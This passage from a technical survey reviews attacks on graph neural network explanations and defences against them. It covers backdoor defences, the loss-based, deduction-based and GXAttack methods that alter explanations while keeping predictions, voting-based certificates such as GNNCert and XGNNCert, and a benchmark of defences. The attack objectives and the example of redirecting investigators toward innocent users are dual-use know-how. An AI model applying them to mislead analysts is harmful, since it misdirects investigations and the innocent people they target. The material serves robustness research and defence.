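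Nguyen and colleagues tested GNN-Infer against UGBA, a backdoor attack designed to be hard to notice. On Cora with a GCN, UGBA succeeded on 99.6% of targets without a defence. GNN-Infer lowered this by 16.2 percentage points, to 83.4%, while two defences that remove edges between dissimilar nodes lowered it by 0.5 and 0.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues describe GNN-Infer as up to 30 times better, which is true of the reductions, but the attack still succeeded on most targets. In the other three tests, on Cora with GraphSAGE and on PubMed with both models, GNN-Infer reduced UGBA's success by only 3.7–5.8 points.

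The MAD defence described earlier kept the success rate of every attack it faced below 4%, although in different experiments. GNN-Infer's deletions lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.3 points, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its rules may not cover every backdoor. If GNNExplainer misses the trigger in step 1, the later steps have no structure to infer a rule from.

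## Attacks that change the explanation and keep the prediction

An attacker can change a GNN's explanation without changing its prediction, whereas GEAttack changes the prediction and tries to keep its own edges out of the explanation. Suppose a GNN flags an account as malicious and an explainer points to the account's links with other malicious accounts. The attacker then links the flagged account to a few innocent users. The GNN still flags the account, but the explainer may now point to the new links, and investigators may turn to the innocent users. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and presents two attacks of this kind.

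### The attacker's problem

Let $E$ be the edges of the clean graph $G$, $y$ the model's correct prediction and $E_S$ the explanatory edges. The attacker looks for a new set of edges $\tilde{E}$, giving a graph $\tilde{G}$ on which the explainer returns different explanatory edges $\tilde{E}_S$:

$$\max_{\tilde{E}} |E_S \setminus \tilde{E}_S| \quad \text{such that} \quad E_S \subseteq \tilde{E}, \quad |(E\cup\tilde{E})\setminus(E\cap\tilde{E})| \le \Delta, \quad \Lambda(G,\tilde{G}) < \tau, \quad f(\tilde{G}) = y.$$

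The first constraint keeps the original explanatory edges in the graph, since an attacker could otherwise delete them. The second is the perturbation budget, and the third is Nettack's test of the degree distribution, with a stricter threshold of about 0.00016 instead of 0.004. The fourth requires the prediction to stay the same.

The attacker knows the explainer's loss function and the edges it returned, but not their mask values or the details of the explainer's training. Li, Pang and colleagues call this "limited knowledge", although both attacks also need the GNN's gradients on masked graphs.

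The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Li, Pang and colleagues therefore replace the count of lost edges with a smoother target. Their attacks try to minimize the sum of the new mask values of the original explanatory edges. If every mask value were exactly 0 or 1, this sum would equal the number of those edges that remain in the explanation.

### The loss-based and deduction-based attacks

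The loss-based attack scores possible changes with the loss $\mathcal{L}(M)$ that the explainer minimises to learn its mask $M$. It fixes the mask values of the original explanatory edges at 0.7 and learns two further masks:

1. One mask covers the existing edges and minimises the loss. The edges with the highest values help the prediction most, so they become candidates for deletion.
2. The other covers the absent edges and maximises the loss. The edges with the highest values become candidates for addition.
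3. With a budget of two, the attack tries two deletions, two additions and one of each. It discards any graph that changes the prediction or fails the degree test, runs the explainer on the rest and keeps the graph whose explanation changed most.

This attack has no direct link to the attacker's aim, because an edge that affects the loss need not displace an explanatory edge. The deduction-based attack instead estimates what mask values the explainer will give to $E_S$. Under gradient descent, the final mask depends on the sum of the gradients at every step. The attacker cannot see the intermediate masks, and assumes that all the explanatory edges share one value that rises from 0. Adding up the gradients along that path gives a simple difference in loss:

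$$\sum_{e\in E_S} m_e \approx \frac{r}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}(M)\big|_{E_S=0} - \mathcal{L}(M)\big|_{E_S=\beta_i}\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the explainer's learning rate, and the $\beta_i$ are four possible final values between 0.7 and 1. By the formula, explanatory edges get high mask values if including them lowers the loss a lot. The attack searches for changes that make this reduction small, then chooses among them as in step 3.

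In the averaging example, a target with a score of 0.2 has neighbours $u$ and $v$ with scores of 1 and 0.6, and a one-edge explanation consists of the edge to $u$. Including that edge lowers the cross-entropy by 0.078, from 0.127 to 0.049. If the attacker adds a neighbour $x$ with a score of 1.8, the model gives class A a high probability with or without $u$, and the reduction shrinks to 0.002. The edge to $u$ is still in the graph, but the explainer is less likely to choose it.

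### Two changed edges, and what random changes do

Li, Pang and colleagues attacked GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT on a GCN, using 40 to 160 correctly classified cases from each of six datasets. Three datasets were synthetic graphs with planted houses or cycles. The others were OGBN-Products (an Amazon co-purchasing network), Reddit-Binary (discussion threads) and Mutagenicity, which the paper calls MUTAG. Each attack could change up to two edges by default and up to ten on OGBN-Products.

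They compared their attacks with two simpler ones. The random attack adds or deletes edges at random, subject to the same constraints. "Kill-hot" deletes the edges with the highest mask values outside the explanation. These are the shares of explanatory edges that each attack replaced on two of the datasets:

| Explainer | Dataset | Random | Kill-hot | Loss-based | Deduction-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
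| GNNExplainer | MUTAG | 34.6% | 42.4% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| | OGBN-Products | 21.1% | 17.6% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| PGExplainer | MUTAG | 44.7% | 55.6% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| | OGBN-Products | 7.7% | 7.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| GSAT | MUTAG | 26.1% | 26.5% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| | OGBN-Products | 11.9% | 8.1% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

On MUTAG, two random changes that left the prediction intact replaced about a third of GNNExplainer's explanatory edges and nearly half of PGExplainer's. Two errors in recording a molecule could therefore substantially alter its explanation, even without an attacker. For both explainers, the deduction-based attack replaced less than twice as many edges as random changes did. On OGBN-Products, it replaced over four times as many of PGExplainer's edges as random changes did, so most of the effect there comes from choosing the edges carefully.

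The table has no comparison in which the graphs were left unchanged. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times on the same unaltered graphs in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*. Two runs differed in 37% of their explanatory edges on the easiest dataset and 77% on the hardest. These figures come from other datasets, so they cannot be subtracted from the table's. Still, some of GNNExplainer's apparent fragility may be ordinary variation between runs. The 2024 paper lists GNNExplainer's learning process as deterministic, however, and if each run there started from the same mask, a rerun would have changed nothing. Variation between runs is a less likely cause for PGExplainer and GSAT, which were chosen for the 2025 paper because their explanations were stable.

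The attacks also replaced a larger share of short explanations than of long ones, as expected when only two edges can change.

### Transfer to other explainers, and two failed countermeasures

The altered graphs also changed the output of explainers the attacks did not target. Li, Pang and colleagues tested CAM, which traces a prediction back through the layers; SA, which uses gradients; GraphSVX, which fits a simpler model; and GEM, which trains a network to generate explanations. Across the six datasets, the deduction-based attack replaced 25–55% of their explanatory edges, while random changes replaced 3–25%. On MUTAG, the attack replaced 53.5% of SA's edges, compared with 17.7% for random changes.

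They also tested two countermeasures. The first compared each altered graph with the clean one on two standard similarity measures. Every pair scored above 0.95, too high to reveal the attack. The comparison also requires a clean copy of the graph, and a defender who had one could explain that copy instead.

The second countermeasure hid the explainer's loss function, so users could only submit graphs and see explanations. The attacker can then substitute a generic loss that combines cross-entropy with a size penalty. On MUTAG, this version of the attack still replaced 42.5% of GNNExplainer's edges and 49.0% of PGExplainer's. Hiding the loss reduced the damage. It removed most of the attack's advantage on PGExplainer, where the result was below the 55.6% for kill-hot and only slightly above that for random changes.

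### GXAttack: full knowledge of the explainer

GXAttack, which Li, Geisler and colleagues developed at about the same time, gives the attacker white-box access to the explainer as well as the GNN. It targets PGExplainer, partly because an attacker can differentiate through it and partly because earlier tests had found its explanations unusually stable. As in PGD, each pair of nodes gets a probability of being flipped. If $p_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$, $\hat{G}$ the altered graph, and $M$ and $\hat{M}$ the masks before and after the attack, GXAttack maximises

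$$\sum_c p_c(G)\ln p_c(\hat{G}) + \beta\big(1-\cos(M,\hat{M})\big).$$

The first term falls if the class probabilities move away from their original values, and the second grows as the angle between the two masks widens. At every step, GXAttack runs the GNN and PGExplainer on the altered graph and follows the gradient through both. The attack otherwise works like PGD.

The tests used seven synthetic graphs with about 60 to 1,000 nodes, built with GraphXAI's generator so that the correct explanations were known. The top quarter of the edges formed each explanation. Accuracy was the number of edges shared with the planted motif, divided by the number in either. On one graph of about 300 nodes containing 50 houses, where accuracy was 0.641 before any change, the results were:

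| Attack | Edges changed | Accuracy afterwards | Predicted classes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.2% |
| Random flips anywhere | 15 | 0.638 | 1.1% |
| Random rewiring near the target | 16 | 0.045 | 19.9% |

Across seven graphs, GXAttack lowered explanation accuracy by 0.09 to 0.27 with three to seven changes, while changing almost no predicted classes. It had less effect on nodes with many neighbours and on those the model classified with over 90% confidence. Longer optimisation strengthened the attack, raising the drop on the graph in the table to 0.364.

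Li, Geisler and colleagues discount the rewiring baseline because it changed so many predictions. But even if explanation accuracy was zero at every node whose class changed, it averaged at most 0.056 at the others, so random changes near the target severely damaged explanations even where they kept the prediction. The comparison with GXAttack is uneven because rewiring made almost three times as many changes. A fairer baseline would make five or six random changes in the target's neighbourhood and discard those that alter the class.

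The transfer results contain a more surprising comparison. Li, Geisler and colleagues ran other explainers on the graphs altered to attack PGExplainer, and included one that picks edges at random. These are the accuracies from one run on the same graph:

| Explainer | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% |
| GradCAM (gradients) | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% |
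| GNN-LRP (decomposition) | 0.713 | 0.394 | 45% |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 | 0.375 | 30% |
| Random | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% |

The random explainer ignores the model, so no attack can mislead it, yet it lost as large a share of its accuracy as most of the other explainers. On the five other graphs in this test, it lost 21–35% and PGExplainer lost 30–37%. Some of the loss must therefore come from the altered graph or the scoring.

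One possible cause of the lower accuracy is the rule that a quarter of the edges form the explanation. If a six-edge motif lies in a neighbourhood of 24 edges, a perfect ranking puts the motif in the top six and scores 1. If added edges enlarge the neighbourhood to 36 edges, the explanation must contain nine, and a perfect ranking scores only 0.67. GXAttack's objective also does not prevent the attack from deleting the motif's edges. If it deletes one, no explainer can return that edge, so every explainer's accuracy falls.

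### Explainers designed for noisy graphs

In *V-InFoR*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect without an attacker. They randomly flipped 20% of the edges in graphs with known motifs and kept the graphs whose predicted class stayed the same. The scores of six explainers fell by 31% on average, compared with 41% in the test mentioned earlier, where an attack changed the prediction.

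Their score combines the share of explanations that are sufficient for the prediction on the altered graph with the share that are necessary for it. Because it does not compare the new explanation with the old one, an explainer that correctly reflected a change in what the model relies on could still score well. The fall in score is therefore better evidence of a fault in the explainers than less overlap between the old and new explanations would be. The explanations were weak mainly on necessity. With 20% noise, 83–87% of them preserved the prediction on their own, but removing them changed it in only 21–28% of cases. Noise may also add redundant evidence for a class, in which case even a correct explanation is unnecessary.

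The explainer V-InFoR is designed to ignore such noise. It learns a mean and a spread for each node's vector from many graphs, then draws the vector at random from that distribution instead of using a fixed one. A small network turns pairs of these vectors into edge probabilities. Training rewards edges that preserve the prediction and penalises the total information they carry about the graph. Unlike a size limit or a rule that the edges must be connected, this penalty allows irregularly shaped explanations.

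With 20% noise, V-InFoR scored 9–29% higher than the best alternative on each of four datasets. The largest gain was on Mutag, where it scored 0.285 and the next best method scored 0.221. It did much worse against a deliberate attack. In their 2025 paper, Li, Pang and colleagues used their earlier attack to change two edges, and 48–84% of V-InFoR's explanatory edges changed. This supported their case for explainers with certificates. However, they didn't compare the result with the effect of random changes or repeated runs, so V-InFoR's random sampling could account for part of the change.

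More recent work also finds instability, though it mostly studies noise instead of attacks.

- *HiSE*, a 2026 paper on graphs with several types of node and edge, adds meaningless features and counts how many each explainer names. *HiSE* (2026) reports that GNNExplainer and two other methods often named more of them than random selection did.
- *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) derives importance scores from an energy function, and reports that they stayed more stable than GNNExplainer's as noise increased.
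- *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that none of the counterfactual explainers it tested stayed acceptably robust across datasets.
- RoHeX, from Lu, Jiao and colleagues, is another explainer built for noisy graphs with several types of node and edge.

Other work looks for an explanation that stays valid after small changes to the graph, even if an explainer would then return different edges. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) requires a counterfactual explanation to hold after any set of up to $k$ edge additions or removals. Checking this is computationally easy in some cases and hard in others.

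### Whether the explanation ought to change

These results show that the explainers are broken only if a correct explanation would have stayed the same, and an unchanged class does not guarantee this. In the averaging example, adding the neighbour $x$ raises the mean from 0.6 to 0.9, so the model still predicts class A. The new edge contributes 0.45 to the mean and the edge to $u$ contributes 0.25. Deleting the new edge lowers the mean by 0.3, while deleting the edge to $u$ lowers it by only 0.03. The correct one-edge explanation is therefore now the edge to $x$. By Li, Pang and colleagues' measure, the attack has replaced 100% of the explanation, even though the new explanation is correct.

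Both research groups treat an unchanged prediction as a sign that the model is still working in much the same way. Li, Geisler and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about small changes. Wang, Yin and colleagues go further and require a robust explainer to filter out any change that leaves the predicted class unchanged. In the example, such an explainer would leave out the edge that influences the model most.

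Some of the evidence suggests that the attacks did change how the model reached its prediction. The deduction-based attack searches for edges that make the original explanatory edges less useful to the prediction, as adding $x$ does. Its altered graphs also affected explainers that work in different ways, and such a change would explain this more simply than a shared flaw in the explainers. GXAttack shifted the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so the model's output changed even though the predicted class did not.

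Other evidence does point to faulty explainers. GNNExplainer gave different explanations for identical graphs, even though the model's computation could not have changed. It also identified meaningless features as important, although a model trained on those features might have learned to use some of them.

An explanation can also change because several are equally good. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) notes that the smallest subgraph that reproduces a prediction need not be unique. If the attacker adds a second neighbour with a score of 1, the new edge has the same effect as the edge to $u$. An explainer may return either edge, so a switch between them is not an error.

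The attack can do harm whichever cause is responsible. If the GNN does rely on the flagged account's links to innocent users, investigators who follow an accurate explanation will still pursue the wrong people. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better explainer would correct a misleading explanation, but a model that relies on planted edges needs its own defence.

### An experiment that would tell the causes apart

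Because the original explanatory edges stay in the graph, a researcher can test the old and new explanations on the same altered graph. If the new explanation is more sufficient and more necessary for the prediction, the model now relies on different edges. If the old one scores higher on both measures, the attack has made the explainer select the wrong edges. Similar scores suggest that both explanations are acceptable.

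Suppose that, after a neighbour is added, an explainer picks the edge to that neighbour instead of the edge to $u$. The table compares two possible added neighbours, $x$ with a score of 1.8 and $z$ with a score of 0.6. As before, the model's probability for class A is $\sigma(5s)$, where $s$ is the mean score.

| Added neighbour | Edge tested | Probability change when only this edge is kept (lower is better) | Probability change when this edge is removed (higher is better) |
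|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | to $u$ (old) | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| | to $x$ (new) | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| $z$ | to $u$ (old) | 0 | 0.041 |
| | to $z$ (new) | 0.072 | 0 |

By both tests, the switch to $x$ is correct and the switch to $z$ is wrong. Neither Li, Pang and colleagues nor Li, Geisler and colleagues report this comparison. It would need two controls: several runs of the explainer on each unaltered graph, and random changes that match the attack's in number and neighbourhood and preserve the prediction.

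Both tests share the out-of-distribution problem of other fidelity scores. Using models with known rules would avoid it. In the GNN-Infer test model, for example, a node becomes visited if one of its neighbours has been visited. Suppose a node has exactly one visited neighbour and the attacker adds an edge to an unvisited one. The reason for the prediction has not changed, so an explainer that now picks the new edge instead of the edge to the visited neighbour is wrong. If the attacker adds an edge to a second visited neighbour instead, either edge is a correct explanation.

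## Certificates for predictions and for explanations

A certificate proves that no set of changes within a stated budget can alter a given output. Researchers summarise these proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If, at a budget of three edges, a model has a certified accuracy of 60% and the strongest known attack leaves it 75% accurate, its true robustness $R(3)$ lies between 60% and 75%. Better attacks or proofs could narrow this range.

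An exact method certifies every prediction that no permitted attack can change. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, developed one for changes to features and edges. They note that existing guarantees do not support some common ways of aggregating neighbours. Two other methods avoid this limitation by running the GNN on many versions of the graph and counting votes, without analysing its calculations. They certify the result of the vote, so the guarantee applies only if the model's owner uses that result instead of the GNN's single prediction.

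### Randomised smoothing

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) extends randomised smoothing to GNNs. The method makes many random copies of a graph, deleting each edge with probability $p_-$ and adding each absent edge with probability $p_+$. The GNN classifies every copy, and the method predicts the most frequent class.

The two probabilities differ because real graphs have far fewer edges than unconnected pairs of nodes. Flipping every pair in Cora-ML with a probability of 0.01 would add about 28 random neighbours to each node, which has six real ones on average.

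The proof relies on the overlap between copies of the clean graph and copies of the attacked one. The simplest case is when the copies only lose edges ($p_+=0$). Suppose each edge is deleted with probability $p_-=0.8$, and the model assigns 95% of the clean graph's copies to class A. If an attacker adds $r$ edges, random deletion removes all of them from a share $0.8^r$ of the attacked graph's copies, which are then distributed like copies of the clean graph. At worst, the model assigns none of the other copies to A. It therefore assigns at least $0.95 \times 0.8^r$ of all the copies to A, which is 0.76 for one added edge, 0.61 for two and 0.49 for three. The certificate requires more than half, so it covers up to two added edges.

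If the attacker deletes $r$ edges instead, a fraction $0.8^r$ of the clean graph's copies already lack those edges. At worst, all the votes against A come from these copies, so A keeps at least $1 - 0.05/0.8^r$ of the vote on the attacked graph. This share stays above one half for up to ten deletions.

Added edges were also the hardest changes to certify in Bojchevski and colleagues' experiments, and unfortunately most attacks add edges. But a certificate against deletions can help if the graph may already contain a few planted edges. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph, and a certificate for ten deletions proves that deleting any ten edges would not change the vote.

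Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, because there are too many possible copies. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million copies and used a statistical lower bound on the winning share, which gives each certificate at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. They concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changed edges. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same method to Cora to compare a GCN with a modified version, GCORN, which had higher certified accuracy against feature changes at every budget.

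### GNNCert: one vote per changed edge

A planted edge can appear in many of the random copies. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts each edge in only one subgraph. A hash function, which turns any text into a reproducible number, uses the identifiers of an edge's two nodes to assign the edge to one of $T$ groups. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes and features but only one group of edges. A graph classifier labels every subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

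The assignment of an edge does not depend on the other edges, so adding or deleting one edge alters one subgraph and at most one vote. Suppose nine subgraphs vote 7 to 2 for class A. Changing two edges can at worst move two votes from A to the runner-up, which leaves A ahead by 5 to 4. Changing three can make it 4 to 5, if the edges fall in three different subgraphs that voted for A and all three switch to the runner-up. In general, if class $y$ has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $n_b$, the vote withstands

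$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_b + \mathbb{1}(y<b) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed edges. The term $\mathbb{1}(y<b)$ is 1 if $y$ has the lower class number, in which case it wins ties, and 0 otherwise. The theorem printed in *GNNCert* lacks the $-1$ and would allow three changes in this example if A had the lower number. The formula in the later XGNNCert paper, given here, is correct.

GNNCert's guarantee has no chance of error and holds for any classifier. The method also needs fewer model runs. On MUTAG, it used 30 subgraphs per molecule and took 8 seconds for testing, while three methods based on random copies used 1,000 copies and took 25–48 seconds.

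Xia and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than those methods in most tests on eight datasets. However, they set both of Bojchevski and colleagues' probabilities to 0.3, which discards the method's main advantage. In an average MUTAG molecule, this setting deletes about six of the 20 bonds and adds about 40 random ones.

On MUTAG, a certificate can also look better than it is. When 20 bonds are divided among 30 subgraphs, at least ten subgraphs contain no bonds. They still contain the atoms' features, which an attacker who changes only bonds cannot alter. A classifier that ignored bonds would be immune to such an attacker, so GNNCert's certified accuracy is informative only if it exceeds that classifier's accuracy.

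In 2025, Li and Wang, in *AGNNCert*, extended deterministic certificates to attackers who change edges, nodes and features together.

### Certificates against poisoning

Voting can also protect against poisoned training data. PGNNCert, described in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), divides the training graph's edges among subgraphs and trains a separate classifier on each. A poisoned edge changes the training data of only one classifier, so two changed edges again cannot overturn a vote of 7 to 2.

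*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, certifying a single model against poisoned node features. It turns the bilevel problem into one that standard optimisation software can solve, using a mathematical description of how very wide networks train. The guarantee holds only for infinitely wide networks.

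*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared edge-poisoning certificates with an ordinary network that ignores the edges. On Cora-ML, dividing the edges among more than about 30 subgraphs made the vote less accurate than that network. PGNNCert's certificates against poisoned edges also fell below this baseline, so they gave a defender no reason to use the graph.

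Their own method, ST-GPA, fills in the sparse subgraphs:

1. Train a GNN on each subgraph.
2. Add edges between the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently places in the same class.
3. Train a second GNN on the denser subgraph and let it vote.

Each subgraph's new edges depend only on that subgraph, so a poisoned edge still affects only one vote. With 800 subgraphs, ST-GPA's certified accuracy exceeded the baseline's on Cora-ML and PubMed for some budgets. There is little room for improvement on Cora-ML, where the ordinary network was 74.0% accurate and a GCN without voting 78.8%.

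ST-GPA can also certify predictions against an attacker who alters training labels, by dividing those labels into groups. But on small datasets it certified almost no predictions against an attacker who could change either one label or one edge. Adding edges within predicted classes assumes homophily, and choosing those edges was too computationally demanding for Gosch and colleagues to certify predictions on OGB-arXiv against poisoned edges.

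### XGNNCert: two votes for one explanation

A certificate for a prediction does not cover its explanation. Changing two edges can alter the explanation without changing the predicted class. In their 2025 paper on provably robust explanations, Li and colleagues introduced XGNNCert, which certifies both the prediction and the explanation for graph classification.

Dividing the edges as in GNNCert leaves too little in each subgraph for an explainer to work with. XGNNCert therefore builds hybrid subgraphs:

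1. Hash every possible pair of nodes, linked or not, into one of $T$ groups.
2. Start hybrid $i$ with the graph's real edges from group $i$.
3. Choose about 30% of the other groups at random and add every possible edge in them, real or not.

The edges from step 3 depend only on the set of nodes, so an attacker who changes real edges cannot affect them. Each changed edge still alters only one hybrid.

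A GNN classifies the hybrids, and the majority decides the class. An explainer then scores the edges of each hybrid assigned to that class, and the top 30% in each hybrid receive one vote each. The $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation. On one dataset, 72.5% of the edges in the explanations were correct when the extra edges were used, and 5% were correct without them.

The theorem gives a number of changes $M_\lambda$ for each overlap $\lambda$. If an attacker changes at most $M_\lambda$ edges, the class stays the same and at least $\lambda$ of the original $k$ explanatory edges remain in the explanation. The class vote must withstand $M_\lambda$ changes by the earlier formula. The edge votes must satisfy

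$$n_l - n_h + \mathbb{1}(l<h) > 2M_\lambda,$$

where $l$ is the explanatory edge with the $\lambda$-th most votes. Its rival $h$ has the $(k-\lambda+1)$-th most votes among the other real edges and the $M_\lambda$ highest-scoring absent ones, which the attacker might add. The factor of 2 allows each change to take one vote from $l$ and give one to $h$.

Suppose three explanatory edges have 20, 18 and 15 votes, the next real edges have 11, 9 and 8, and no absent edge has more than 8. Ignoring ties, the edge votes give these guarantees:

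| Edges certain to remain | Votes compared | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 15 and 11 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 18 and 9 | 4 |
| 1 of 3 | 20 and 8 | 5 |

The theorem assumes that the attacker leaves the original explanatory edges in the graph and does not add or remove nodes. Li and colleagues also treat the class and explanation on the clean graph as correct.

### Certified sizes and lost accuracy

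Li and colleagues tested XGNNCert on three synthetic datasets, each with a known motif (a house, diamond or wheel), and two sets of molecules. In Benzene, the correct explanation is a benzene ring. In FC, it is a fluoride and a carbonyl group. These are the results without an attack, using a GCN, PGExplainer and 70 hybrids:

| Dataset | Correct classes, GCN | Correct classes, XGNNCert | Correct explanatory edges, PGExplainer | Correct explanatory edges, XGNNCert |
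|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 92.0% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Diamond | 96.5% | 93.5% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Wheel | 91.5% | 90.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Benzene | 75.8% | 72.3% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| FC | 71.1% | 69.2% | 53.1% | 37.3% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that XGNNCert maintains the accuracy of the original classifiers and explainers is roughly true for the house and diamond datasets, but on FC the share of correct explanatory edges fell by almost a third. Using 50 hybrids halved that loss.

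On the house dataset, XGNNCert guaranteed that two explanatory edges would remain after an average of 6.2 edge changes. That number is large relative to the graphs' roughly 16 edges, but two edges are only a third of the six-edge house. (The paper's text gives the house five edges, but its dataset table gives six.) When the earlier attack changed two edges, 0–7% of XGNNCert's explanatory edges changed, compared with 48–84% of V-InfoR's.

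### Large budgets, injected nodes and cost

A vote among $T$ subgraphs can withstand at most $T/2$ changes. Certifying Cora against the usual 5% budget of 253 edges would take more than 500 subgraphs, with about ten edges in each. Increasing $T$ therefore extends the guarantee but weakens each vote. Raising the number of hybrid subgraphs from 50 to 90 generally increased XGNNCert's certified budgets, but the share of correct explanatory edges on FC fell from 45% to 33%.

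When PGNNCert divides the graph by edges, each link of an injected node counts against the edge budget, so one node with three links would invalidate the guarantee for a vote of 7 to 2. Xia and colleagues tried dividing the nodes instead, so that each node belongs to one subgraph. For one added or deleted node, this gave a certified accuracy of 59% on MUTAG, which is modest for a dataset with only two classes.

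XGNNCert needs $T$ runs of the explainer per graph, although they can run in parallel. Its hybrids also become very large on large graphs. For a graph the size of Cora, each would have over 900,000 edges, compared with about 5,000 in the original. Li and colleagues think XGNNCert could in principle handle node classification, but it would need a new way to divide the graph.

### Whether a certified explanation is a good one

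XGNNCert's theorem is about how many edges the explanations before and after an attack share, whether or not those edges are correct. On the house dataset, an average of between one and two of the six explanatory edges were wrong, so both of the edges guaranteed to remain could be wrong in some graphs. On FC, most of the explanatory edges were wrong before any attack.

A strong certificate for the class also limits how much any explanation can matter to the prediction. If the vote is certified against six changed edges, deleting the house's six edges cannot change the predicted class. The average certified budget of 6.2 suggests that this holds for many graphs in the dataset, even though the house is supposed to explain the label. Such an explanation may be sufficient for the prediction, but it cannot be necessary.

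The hybrids may be the reason. A graph with 16 edges can supply real edges in step 2 to at most 16 of the 70 hybrids. The other 54 or more would be identical for any graph with the same nodes and features, so their votes do not depend on its edges. This makes the result hard to attack, but it also means that an explanation based on edges can account for less of the result. Comparing XGNNCert with a classifier that ignores edges, as Gosch and colleagues did for poisoning, would show how much of XGNNCert's robustness comes from ignoring edges.

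## What defences do to explanations and to each other

XGNNCert protects a prediction and its explanation together, but it replaces the model with a vote. Most other defences change the graph or the training, and their designers rarely considered explanations, which these changes could still affect. A filter can remove edges that an explainer would have highlighted, and a model trained to resist small changes may rely on different features. Defences can also interfere with one another, which matters when a model needs protection from both poisoning and evasion.

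### A benchmark of seven defences

In their May 2025 benchmark, Lukyanov and colleagues compared explanations of defended and undefended models. They used two-layer versions of GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN, and three-layer versions of GCN and GraphSAGE, on the Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers graphs. They trained each model without a defence and with each of seven defences.

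The defences against poisoning were Jaccard filtering and GNNGuard. The five against evasion were adversarial training, gradient regularisation, defensive distillation, quantisation and an autoencoder. Quantisation rounds every feature value to one of eight levels, which can erase small changes. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct features after the defender has added noise to them. Adversarial training used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts each feature by a small fixed amount, here 0.01, in the direction that raises the loss, so it prepared models for small changes to features but not for edges added by an attacker.

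In each round, Lukyanov and colleagues picked ten random nodes per graph and used GNNExplainer to explain every model's predictions for those nodes. To measure stability, they randomly changed up to 5% of the features and removed up to 5% of the nodes. The ranges below cover the averages for the seven defences.

| Graphs | Layers | Defence | Fidelity | Share of mask kept | Stability distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
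| Citation | 2 | None | 0.846 | 0.347 | 1.504 |
| | | Seven defences | 0.994–0.999 | 0.007–0.020 | 0.160–0.304 |
| Citation | 3 | None | 0.760 | 0.350 | 1.607 |
| | | Seven defences | 0.995 | 0.005–0.035 | 0.120–0.271 |
| Amazon | 2 | None | 0.796 | 0.798 | 2.227 |
| | | Seven defences | 0.883–0.908 | 0.306–0.361 | 0.458–1.014 |
| Amazon | 3 | None | 0.925 | 0.574 | 2.436 |
| | | Seven defences | 0.843–0.856 | 0.235–0.241 | 0.482–0.991 |

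Consistency between runs was at least 0.99 in every group, so it barely distinguishes the models. Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that defences improve interpretability, probably because they act like regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting fine details. They say adversarial training is an exception that harms stability, but their tables don't support this. On two-layer citation models, the distance with adversarial training was 0.257, far below the 1.504 without a defence. The autoencoder had the worst stability of the seven defences in all four groups.

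### Which direction is better

The fidelity formula printed by Lukyanov and colleagues measures a change in the model's output, so lower values should be better. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) treats lower values of the corresponding score as better, but Lukyanov and colleagues use an arrow to mark higher values as better. If their formula were right and the arrow wrong, the defended models would have the least faithful explanations in three of the four groups.

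More likely, the tables may contain something other than what the formula describes, such as the share of nodes whose predicted class the explanation preserves. This is an inference, but the SubgraphX results support it. SubgraphX's fidelity was exactly 1.000, with no variation, for every defence and for the undefended models. Under the printed formula, every model would have had to give its class a probability of 1 on the full graph and 0 on the explanation, which would be much more unusual than explanations that always preserve the class.

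Even if higher fidelity is better, the benchmark's conclusion does not hold for three-layer models on the Amazon graphs, where fidelity was 0.925 without a defence and 0.843–0.856 with one. These averages have a spread of about 0.10, so the gap may be due to chance. *Framework GNN-AID Graph Neural Network Analysis, Interpretation and Defense*, a later paper by Lukianov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues on the team's software, lists "reduced fidelity under defense" as an example of a trade-off that researchers can study. It gives no figures for this trade-off, but the wording contradicts the benchmark's conclusion.

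### What the nearly empty masks contain

On two-layer citation models, defended explanations kept only 0.7–2% of the mask. High fidelity might then mean only that the model's predictions don't depend on what the explainer hid, as with the nearly empty explanations described earlier.

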